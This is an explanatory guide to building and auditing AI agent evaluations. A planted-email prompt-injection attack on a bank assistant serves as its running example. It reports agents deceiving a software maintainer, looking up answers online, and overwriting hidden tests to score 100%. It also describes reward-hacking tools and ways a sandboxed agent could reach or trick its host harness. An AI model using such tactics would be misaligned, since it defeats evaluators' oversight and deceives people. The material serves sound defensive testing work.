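- Since 14 October, Inspect has by default blocked Docker configurations that let a sandbox write to a folder on the host. A tester who needs this has to choose an option marked unsafe.
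- Since 15 October, reading a file from a Docker sandbox no longer makes the host unpack an archive that the agent controls, which could also have filled the host's disk.
- Since 28 October, such reads have used the permissions of the sandbox's default user instead of a privileged route. This makes it harder for an agent to trick the harness into fetching a protected file, although it changes little if the default user is the administrator.
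- The same release closed the gap in transcript recording and stopped Inspect from loading code named in a log without the reader's consent. On 31 October, the institute extended this protection to the command that re-scores old logs.

A model can sometimes affect the host without using a sandbox. Until 6 October, Inspect downloaded images from any web address in the output of Mistral's models. It now records the address as text.

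Tool-call approval also had faults. If an approver chose to modify a call but supplied no new version, Inspect ran the original. In other cases, the arguments shown to the approver could differ from those the tool received. Inspect now also blocks certain remote tools while an approval policy is active, because the model's provider would run them without approval.

These entries show that a tester can configure a sandbox correctly and still be exposed through the software around it. One precaution is to run the harness on a separate machine that holds only the keys and files the current test needs. The entries aren't evidence that any agent exploited the faults they describe. They also don't show that Inspect is less secure than other platforms, since a platform with no published fixes may have had less scrutiny.

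### Realism and containment

The safest test has no network access, but it can miss important behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave models network access so that they had the same resources as a capable human attacker, who can look things up and download tools. One agent invented identities to deceive a software maintainer. Without network access, it couldn't have done this, and the run might have been recorded as an ordinary failure to solve the challenge.

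Open internet access can also make a result less valid. OpenAI wanted to test whether its models could find and exploit a vulnerability themselves, but the agents searched for the answers online.

Containment can change the test in less obvious ways. In one of Hawk's strictest set-ups, the proxy accepts each connection before it has reached the destination, so every port appears open to an agent that scans a machine, and a test of network scanning would give meaningless results. A capable model might also notice such oddities and conclude that nothing around it is real. Anthropic's incidents show why that belief matters. Claude was told in its prompt that it was offline, and it then treated real companies as part of the exercise. Testers should therefore describe the network accurately in the prompt and state which systems are out of bounds, unless they want to see what the model does without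 that information.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with the company's production harness and standing instructions than with the lighter set-up for research models. A test without such safeguards can measure what a model is able to do, but probably exaggerates how often the finished product would do it. A tester who wants to know both needs to run both versions, and the version without safeguards needs a stronger sandbox.

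A simulated network is often a good compromise. Suppose the bank's assistant can open links, and one of the planted emails links to a web page with further instructions. With no network, the link would produce an error, and the attack would fail whether or not the assistant would have followed those instructions. The tester can instead put a copy of the page on a server that only the sandbox can reach, and set the fake mail server to accept messages to any address without delivering them.

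Before the run, the tester should also try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and through each of the assistant's tools, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. This check takes a few lines of code. It can't find a route that the tester hasn't thought of, but it would detect a machine that everyone wrongly believes is offline.

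## Adding new tests and checking that they work

The bank will need new tests as attackers find new techniques and the assistant gains new tools. Dioptra and Inspect both let people add a test without changing the platform's own code. Neither platform can verify that the new test measures what its author intended, so somebody has to check that separately.

### Registering a function in Dioptra

A Dioptra contributor writes an ordinary Python function and puts the line `@pyplugs.register` above it. As NIST's *Plugins* explains, the contributor also has to register the function with the platform, giving a name and a type for each input and output. The input names must match those in the code exactly. A leak checker for the bank's test might look like this:

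```python
from dioptra import pyplugs

@pyplugs.register
def find_leaks(transcripts: list, outside_address: str) -> tuple[float, int]:
    finished = [t for t in transcripts if t["finished"]]
    leaks = [t for t in finished if link_sent_to(t, outside_address)]
    return len(leaks) / len(finished), len(finished)
```

Here `link_sent_to` is a helper function that the contributor writes separately. The contributor would register two inputs, the transcripts and the outside address, and two outputs, the attack success rate and the number of finished cases. Dioptra assigns the returned values to the registered outputs in order. If the contributor registers only one output, Dioptra keeps the success rate and discards the number of cases, so a reader couldn't tell six successes in 100 cases from three in 50.

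### What type checking can catch

Dioptra has built-in types for text, numbers and true-or-false values, and contributors can define more. In NIST's tutorial *Adding Inputs and Outputs*, the reader must define a type for arrays of numbers before registering a function that returns one. A type can also describe a structure, such as a list of whole numbers or a record with named fields. According to NIST's *Plugin Parameter Types*, Dioptra validates an entrypoint by comparing each step's declared output type with the declared input type of the step that uses it.

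Suppose a tester mistakenly connects the inboxes to `find_leaks`, which needs the transcripts. The check catches this mismatch before anyone runs a job if the contributor gave inboxes and transcripts different types. It misses the mismatch if the contributor chose the built-in type `any`, which accepts everything.

A declaration can also be wrong. In one of NIST's examples, a function returns a record containing a name and a number, but its type hint specifies that every value is a number. Python runs the function anyway. NIST registers the correct type here, but Dioptra can also fill in types from the hints, and a contributor who relied on this would have registered the wrong one.

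A test can measure the wrong thing even when every type is declared correctly. An attack success rate of 6% and a resistance rate of 94% are both numbers, so a type check can't detect that one has been used in place of the other. It also can't detect that a tester has swapped the ordinary emails and the planted emails if both are lists of messages. If `link_sent_to` searches for last month's reset link, the types still match, but the test records every attack as failed.

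### Packaging a test for Inspect

To add a test to Inspect, a tester writes a `@task` function like the one in the bank's example. The tester can keep the function in their own folder or distribute it in a Python package. Custom parts can be packaged too. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Approvers* shows a configuration file that refers to a custom tool-call approver by its package name and its own name. The bank could put its fake mail tools and scorer in a package, and another team could install and use them without copying any code.

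Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that it has more than 200 tests, covering coding, reasoning, knowledge and agent tasks. The collection began in May 2024 as a set of examples, and its rules for contributors have changed several times since.

At first, anyone could submit the code for a test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the maintainers looked for tests with research citations, clear methods and existing results to compare against, and organised volunteers into five-week cohorts to write the code. Later, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required each submission to include a report on whether the test's name, dataset and scoring were valid, and an analysis of transcripts from each model the contributor had tried. A human maintainer then reviewed the code.

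On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Its *About the Register* gives two reasons: tests that share one package can need conflicting versions of the same library, and checking every submission thoroughly took too much effort. Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists the tests in a register.

A register entry is a short file that gives the repository's address and one exact commit. Automated checks confirm that the file is valid, the repository is public, the commit exists and the name is not already taken. For a new entry or a significant change, Inspect Evals also has Claude review the code to check that the test has a dataset and a scorer, that the description is accurate and that there are no obvious security problems. A maintainer can waive Claude's objections. Tests no longer have to follow the collection's guidance on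 validity and scoring to be listed, although the maintainers plan to show users how well each test follows it. A listing is therefore weaker evidence of quality than acceptance into the older collection was.

The maintainers have since restricted repairs as well. They used to welcome bug fixes from anyone, but according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, they now accept code only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault should report it and upload Inspect logs that demonstrate it, after removing any passwords or personal data. The logs let a maintainer see whether the fault is in the test or in the reporter's set-up. The reporter then has to wait for an approved person to make the repair, even if they already know how to do it.

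### Reviewing a test as untrusted code

A downloaded test is a program, and testers often run it on a machine that holds access keys. Because Inspect runs a tool's own code outside the sandbox, a malicious test could steal those keys without involving the model. A Dioptra plugin is also ordinary Python and can access any files and credentials available to the worker.

The register's security review checks for code that mines cryptocurrency, sends credentials elsewhere or runs arbitrary shell commands. It also checks for tests that run model-written code in Inspect's `local` sandbox, which does not isolate the code. This should stop crude attacks, but a careful attacker might still hide the harmful part or add text to mislead the language model reviewing the code.

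If a register entry lists an exact commit, the author can't change the registered code unnoticed, because a new version requires a change to the entry. However, the test may install other packages, and their versions can still change unless the author has locked them too.

Before using an outside test, the bank should have a reviewer read the code and the list of packages it installs. The tester can then try the test on a separate machine without network access, using Inspect's mock model, which returns prepared replies and needs no API key. When the author publishes an update, the reviewer can read only the changes between the two commits.

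### Version numbers and changed scores

Adding cases to a test changes what its total score means. Suppose 6 of the bank's 100 planted emails work, and the tester adds 50 emails that use a new technique. If 12 of the new ones work, the attack success rate doubles from 6% to 12% (18 of 150), even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Repairing a test can have the same effect. If a formatting error had kept ten of the original emails out of the inbox, the test would have counted them as failed attacks. Removing those emails would raise the attack success rate from 6% (6 of 100) to 6.7% (6 of 90). Fixing the error instead would let those ten attacks reach the assistant, and some might work.

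Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each test a version with a number and a letter. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the cases, the prompt or the scoring. The letter changes when old commands may stop working, for example after a setting's name changes from `max_toks` to `max_tokens`. The two parts are independent, so a test at version 1-C becomes 2-C if new cases are the only change. The whole package also has its own version under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*.

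A higher number doesn't show how much the scores moved or in which direction. The bank can find out by reporting scores for the old and new emails separately, which gives 6% and 24% in the example. If only the scorer has changed, the bank can just re-score the saved transcripts, but if the prompt has changed, it needs new runs.

The test's version also doesn't specify which version of the platform the test ran on. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 works with Inspect 0.3.285 or any later release, so two teams can run the same version of a test on different versions of Inspect.

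Dioptra saves the old configuration as a snapshot whenever someone modifies an entrypoint, according to NIST. This gives a more complete history than a version number, but a reader has to work out which changes affected the results.

### Trying the test on targets with known behaviour

Laboratory scientists check a procedure by running it on controls, samples whose correct result they already know. A tester can check a new test the same way, using short scripts that take the assistant's place and whose correct scores are known. The bank wants its assistant to be useful and safe, so the test needs two scores, one for whether the attack succeeded and one for whether the user got an accurate summary.

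| Script in place of the assistant | Expected attack success rate | Expected summary score | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the mail and obeys every instruction in it | 100% | 100% | Planted emails don't arrive, or the scorer misses leaks |
| Summarises the mail and ignores instructions in it | 0% | 100% | The scorer counts harmless actions as leaks, or rejects good summaries |
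| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | The scorer accepts an empty summary |

The first script is a target known to fail, and the second is one known to pass. The second is also a *reference solution*, which shows that the user's task is possible and that the scorer accepts a correct answer. It can also show whether the limits on messages and time are high enough. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends including a reference solution with each test, with a name that clearly distinguishes it from a real agent.

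The do-nothing script exposes a fault that has affected τ-bench, a well-known benchmark for customer service agents. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the booking database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%.

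Attack tests are even more prone to this fault, because an assistant that does nothing resists every attack. If the bank measured only leaks, an update that stopped the assistant from opening emails would look like a perfect defence.

Scripts behave only in ways their author thought of, so a real model might leak the link in a form that the obedient script never produces. It is therefore worth also running the test on an older model known to be vulnerable. If the test uses a judge, the tester should also compare its verdicts with human labels. Inspect Evals suggests starting with 50 to 100 labels.

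A check is useful only if it can fail. On 25 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute corrected one of the automated checks on Inspect's own code, noting that the change made it "able to fail". To find a check that cannot fail, developers can deliberately break the code it covers and see whether it still passes.

### Reading transcripts and using a second harness

Controls can't reveal every shortcut a capable agent might find, so the tester also has to read what real agents did. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns. If an agent keeps failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible to complete, and if it succeeds only on the hardest ones, it may have found a shortcut.

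Researchers found a fault in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed every time in trial runs, which was suspicious. They could contact the server directly because it was on the same network. After the researchers blocked this direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

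Software can help testers review long transcripts. Inspect Evals describes a workflow that uses Inspect Scout, a tool for searching transcripts, and has a coding agent write new searches for each test. A search finds only what its author looked for, so testers should also read a random sample of transcripts in full, including some where nothing seems wrong.

Running the same cases on a second harness can expose faults in the software that runs the test. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to compare their results with an existing implementation, where there is one, and to document the causes of any differences. A difference may be due to a bug or just to a different prompt layout. Matching results are weaker evidence that the test works if both harnesses use the same dataset, because any errors in the dataset will affect both.

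### Checklists for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned advice of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates two ways a benchmark can go wrong:

- *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability in question. The impossible tasks in τ-bench break this rule.
- *Outcome validity* means that the scorer passes an agent only if it has completed the task. A coding test that accepts a broken program breaks this one.

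Other questions on the checklist cover reporting, such as whether the benchmark's developers disclose known faults and give margins of error. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. They found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

Some of the faults had a large effect on scores. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the hidden tests. In the web browser section of OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of 46 problems had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

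The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench. Its scorer detected one kind of database attack by looking for a delay command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without running. The researchers found that this had inflated the success rate by about 33 percentage points.

The researchers gave every item on the checklist equal weight, so the total is a poor guide to how serious a benchmark's faults are. A single isolation failure made SWE-Lancer's scores meaningless. The checklist may be more useful for disclosing a benchmark's faults. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through it for a new benchmark and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

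*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions aimed at *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task. It also presents BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for faults that allow reward hacking and prove that they can be exploited. BenchJack was tested on ten benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task, and found 219 faults in total.

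BenchJack can study the scoring code, which an agent taking the test may not see, so its results don't show that published scores came from cheating. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, automated repairs reduced the share of tasks it could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10%. BenchJack attacked the benchmarks both before and after the repairs, so a different attacker might find faults it missed.

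*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a test in which the agents couldn't see the scoring code. The researchers told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. In 409 of the tasks (22%), at least one model found a way to pass without solving the task. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how many tasks are open to cheating, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

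### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified had already gone through an unusually careful review. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 programming problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. An agent passes a problem if its code change passes a set of hidden tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

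- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Picking problems a model fails helps find tests that reject correct solutions, but it is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, since a model tends to pass those. An earlier study, which Zhu and colleagues cite, looked for tests that accept wrong solutions and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the problems despite submitting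 incorrect solutions. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit as evidence of tests that accept wrong solutions, but it mainly found tests that reject correct ones.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, little more than the best published score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI attributes this to training data. All the models it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, which had been public for years.

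OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Software engineers, five per task, also reviewed them and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

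These percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither group reviewed them, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers may have called some sound tasks broken. They saw only suspicious tasks, so the audit doesn't show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have provided a control.

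The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of the tests may have been too lenient, or the model may have known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

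OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure its models, but someone outside the company has also found these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an individual who audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The estimate is informal and covers fewer kinds of fault than OpenAI's. The writer had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

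### A fault in a shared scorer

Two of Inspect's shared scorers, `exact` and `f1`, had the bug that gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so it could affect any test that used them. Both *normalise* text before comparing it, which means removing differences that shouldn't matter. For example, if normalising removes punctuation and the correct answer is a semicolon, nothing remains of it.

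A reference solution wouldn't have exposed this bug, because correct answers also got full marks. A script that answers every question wrong would have exposed it, provided the tester looked at individual cases. If the bug affected 3 questions in 1,000, the script would have scored 0.3% instead of zero, which is easy to dismiss as lucky guesses.

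## Using the same tests from development to outside audit

So far the bank has written and run the email-assistant test itself. Suppose instead that the developer of the underlying model wrote the test and shared it as a package. The developer could run it during training, the bank could run it before buying access to the model, and an outside assessor could run it to check either one's claims. All three could use the same cases and scorer, but each would have different access and a different decision to make.

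| Stage | Who runs the test | Access | Decision | What to hand on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developer's product and security teams | Plans, perhaps a prototype | Which tools an assistant needs, and what counts as failure | The claim to test, the success rule and the reasons for the cases |
| Training checkpoints | Developer's training team | Weights and training data | Whether to change the training | Results for every checkpoint, including rejected ones |
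| Pre-release | Developer's security team, sometimes an outside evaluator | Release candidate, with and without filters | Whether to release, and with what safeguards | Exact model version, logs and known failures |
| Purchase | Bank | Hosted model | Which model to buy, and on what terms | The bank's own results, and the version and notice of changes agreed with the provider |
| Operation | Bank's engineers | The assistant's code and logs, and the hosted model | Whether to ship a change | Failures, fixes and incidents |
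| Audit | Outside assessor | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Whether the evidence supports the claim | A report that states its method and limits |

### From design to purchase

According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), the most expensive safety failures almost always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong. For the email assistant, the obvious question is whether a product that summarises mail needs to send any. Without a `send_mail` tool, the assistant can't carry out the planted instruction, so removing the tool is a more reliable fix than training the model to ignore the instruction.

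If the product does need the tool, the team should write down the success rule and the highest acceptable attack success rate before seeing any results. Clarity, Microsoft's design-stage tool, prompts engineers with questions about their plans and saves the answers as text files alongside the code. An auditor could later use the history of those files to check whether the team relaxed the rule after a bad result.

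A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model partway through training. An early checkpoint may resist the attack only because it can't use the mail tools. Suppose the attack succeeds in 2% of cases against the first checkpoint, 20% against the second and 6% against the third, while the share of accurate summaries is 10%, 85% and 84%. The first checkpoint was too weak to follow anyone's instructions. The drop from 20% to 6% is better evidence of resistance than the initial 2%, because the summaries stayed almost as accurate.

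Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also makes that score look better than it should. If every email had a 10% chance of working against each of ten checkpoints, the lowest of the ten success rates would typically be between 5% and 6%. The developer should test the chosen checkpoint again with new emails before quoting a figure.

Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a model before its release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the evaluation group's assessments of models from OpenAI and Meta. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, than in those models. Readers can learn little about the absolute risk from this comparison unless they know how risky the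 other models were. The evaluator also has to record which version it tested, because the developer may keep training the model or change its filters before release.

When a bank considers buying a model, the developer may quote an attack success rate of 3%. But the developer measured that rate with its own agent, and the bank will use a different one, so the bank has to run the test again.

 

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends scoring every model's replies the same way but allows the prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. A bank comparing two models can therefore write different standing instructions for each, as it would in the finished product, but it should test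 both with the same emails and scorer.

The guidance also advises evaluators to document each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect. Otherwise, a bank that tried twenty prompts with model A and one with model B could mistake the effect of its extra work on model A's prompts for a difference between the models.

### Turning red-team findings into permanent tests

In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source framework for testing agents. It is built on PyRIT, but Microsoft designed PyRIT for security researchers who probe a finished system, and RAMPART for the engineers who are still building one. A finding becomes a permanent test in four steps:

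1. The red team discovers that an email disguised as a notice from the IT department makes the assistant forward the reset link.
2. An engineer writes an *adapter*, a thin layer of code that lets RAMPART send requests to the assistant and see its tool calls. One adapter can serve many tests.
3. The engineer writes the finding as a test, which specifies the email to plant, the user's request and the action that must not follow.
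4. The team adds the test to its *continuous integration* system, which runs checks automatically whenever someone proposes a change to the code. If the test fails, the system can block the change.

Microsoft's *RAMPART Documentation* gives an example in which a user asks for a summary of quarterly reports, and the test checks whether the agent called a tool named `send_email`. That check is enough for an agent that has no reason to send email. The bank's assistant may have good reasons to send email, so its test also has to check the recipient and look for the link. RAMPART lets engineers combine several checks into one condition.

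Because an agent's behaviour varies, RAMPART can run the same test several times and apply a rule to the results. Microsoft's example is a rule that an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten independent runs, the assistant passes if at least eight are safe:

| True share of runs with a leak | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 38% |

Such a test can still miss a regression, so Microsoft's claim that an issue it covers "never silently regresses" is too strong. If a code change raises the leak rate from 5% to 30%, it still has a 38% chance of passing, or 76% if the engineer reruns a failed check up to twice. With 100 runs and the same 80% threshold, the chance of passing on the first try is about 2%. The bank should also set a much stricter threshold than 80% for leaked reset links, since an attacker who can send ten emails, each with a 20% chance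 of working, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests that run only when the bank's code changes will miss changes to a hosted model, so the bank also needs to run them on a schedule, perhaps every night.

### When developers tune to the tests

RAMPART makes engineers responsible for writing the tests, running them and fixing failures as they would any other bug. This lets them respond quickly, but they also know exactly which tests they have to pass. An engineer might fix the IT-notice attack by adding an instruction never to forward password-reset links. Every existing test would then pass, but an attack email asking for the latest invoice might still work.

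Microsoft wants teams to check that a fix also holds against variants of the original attack, and RAMPART can generate adversarial text for this. However, engineers who see the variants can tune to them too.

A better safeguard is to keep some tests from the engineers. Suppose the red team has 100 emails, gives 60 to the engineers and holds back 40. Before a fix, 20% of the emails in each group work: 12 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. After the fix, none of the 60 work, but 7 of the 40 still do. The rate for the emails the engineers hadn't seen has barely moved, from 20% to 17.5%. The combined rate has fallen from 20% to 7%, which makes the fix look more effective than it is against unseen emails.

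The red team should hold back whole techniques rather than a random selection of emails. If the hidden and development tests both contain variations on the IT notice, a fix for that one disguise will improve both scores. Once the red team shows an engineer a hidden email that worked, that email belongs with the development tests, and the red team has to write a replacement.

NIST has begun to offer outside testing on data withheld from models beforehand. The programme will initially focus on large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The bank could ask an outside assessor to keep a private set of emails in the same way, although NIST's programme doesn't test email assistants.

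### First, second and third parties

NIST lists three ways to use Dioptra for testing models. A first party assesses models throughout development, a second party assesses them during acquisition or in an evaluation laboratory, and a third party assesses them during an audit or compliance check. One organisation can have more than one of these roles. The bank, for example, is a second party when it tests the developer's model and a first party when it tests its own assistant.

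Dioptra's definitions describe what the tester does and don't guarantee independence. An auditor who runs only the tests the developer supplies, on a model the developer selects, is still doing third-party testing under these definitions.

NIST also says that several organisations or teams can share one installation of Dioptra and reuse each other's components. This could be awkward for an audit. The description of version 1.1.0 lists user logins "with access controls coming soon", and NIST's 2024 catalogue entry, *Dioptra Test Platform*, has the same wording. Logins alone don't limit what each user may see or change, and Dioptra's single user group, which NIST calls "public", doesn't separate the parties either.

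If the developer, the bank and the auditor shared an installation with no further controls, the developer might be able to read the auditor's hidden emails. It is safer for each party to run its own copy on its own machines. Someone then has to transfer the plugins, entrypoints and artifacts between the copies and check that they arrived unchanged.

Finished guidance may also take time. The Dioptra software is available, but NCCoE's project list, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the Dioptra project's status as "Preparing Draft".

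### Why evaluators adopted Inspect

Apollo Research had built its own evaluation framework and run tens of thousands of test cases on it before switching to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says one reason was that converting tests to its partners' frameworks had been painful. If both sides use Inspect, they can share tests without rewriting them and discuss problems in the same terms.

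Apollo also expected to save work, because it thought Inspect would gain features that would take Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents and tools for tests that examine a model's internal workings. UK AISI cites this as a reason for the switch, but its wording could suggest that Inspect already had both features.

By switching to Inspect, Apollo gave up some control over design and accepted that new features might take longer to arrive. Its old framework checked data types more strictly than Inspect did at the time, and Apollo expected to spend weeks converting tests and fixing the resulting bugs. The quick responses of Inspect's developers during the trial helped persuade Apollo to switch.

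METR's Hawk platform runs Inspect tests, and METR also contributes to Inspect's code. UK AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the project and that other government institutions, which it doesn't name, use Inspect.

When many organisations use the same platform, an auditor can more easily rerun a developer's test, but a bug in a shared scorer will affect both results. An auditor who wants an independent check should rewrite at least the scorer, or run a sample of cases on another platform.

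### Who owns the tool and who controls the test

Promptfoo is a popular open-source tool for evaluating and attacking applications built on language models. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company behind the tool and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. OpenAI said Frontier would include automated red teaming and reports to help customers document tests and meet compliance requirements. The deal wasn't final at the time, but Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI.

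OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a conflict of interest, because people use the tool to test both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. Webster and D'Angelo promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting a diverse range of models. The open licence protects users because anyone can read the published code and, if OpenAI changed it to favour its own models, copy and maintain an earlier version.

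But a company could bias the tool without an obvious change to the code, for example by being quicker to fix faults that affect its own models or slower to add attacks that work well against them. Some of the tool may also lie outside the published code. The Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a directory of security products, reports that the free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month, which suggests that part of it depends on a service the company controls. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has biased any results.

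NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent also sell AI products and maintain red-teaming tools, so Promptfoo isn't unusual. If a bank built its assistant on Frontier with an OpenAI model and sent an auditor only Frontier's test report, OpenAI would have supplied the model, the test and the record. The auditor should ask for the transcripts and repeat some of the attacks with a tool from another organisation.

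Even with a neutral tool, a developer that chooses the tests can pick attacks it has already trained the model to resist. It can also limit what an outsider examines, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to look at only one week of the July 2026 incident. Auditors should therefore be free to add test cases and follow up unexpected results.

Before release, an outside evaluator usually has to test whatever version of the model the developer provides. The bank has an advantage because it can test the service that ordinary customers use. If its contract allows, it should repeat a few cases from an account that the provider doesn't associate with testing.

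Whoever holds the right to publish decides which results the public sees. If the developer can veto a report, published reports will tend to be favourable even when every evaluator is honest. Before the test starts, the developer and evaluator should agree on who can publish and how long the developer has to fix a dangerous flaw before the evaluator describes it publicly.

### What standards and laws require

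Most documents on how to test AI systems are voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, and the International Network's guidance builds on it. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview of testing. They are also preparing Part 7, on red teaming, and Part 8, on systems that generate text. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists Part 7 as a work item that began in April 2025.

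The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose models and stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

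| Document | Force | Test methods | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks | Practices for analysing and reporting results |
| International Network guidance | Voluntary | Check automated scoring against human judgements on a sample | Document each revision of the test and its effect |
| ISO/IEC Part 2 | Voluntary | Apply ISO's general software-testing standards to AI | Follow the documentation rules in those standards |
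| ISO/IEC Part 7 | Voluntary, unfinished | Guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming | Not final |
| ISO/IEC Part 8 | Voluntary, unfinished | Assess quality and safety, including by red teaming | Best practices for documentation |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Law | Use standardised, up-to-date protocols and carry out adversarial testing | Document the adversarial testing |
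| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | No test method prescribed | An audit report that describes its method and the information reviewed |

This guidance doesn't cover the bank's test, which attacks an agent. The International Network's document excludes both red teaming and agent evaluations, and NIST AI 800-2 covers agents only through automated benchmarks. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on the AI 800-2 draft, argues that NIST should treat reliability, not just accuracy, as a main goal of evaluation. NIST (2026) has since taken comments on another draft, a testing framework called the TEVV-Athlon.

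Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, *internal validity* (the result reflects the property under test and not a fault in the procedure) and *external validity* (the result holds outside the test conditions).

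Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Similar laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since traditional auditors may lack technical expertise and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

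The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which largely means whether it published and followed its own safety framework. A developer that promises only weak tests in its framework could therefore pass. But the framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so voluntary guidance may come to influence what auditors expect.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. An auditor who wanted to re-score transcripts with a different judge would then have to run that judge on the developer's machines.

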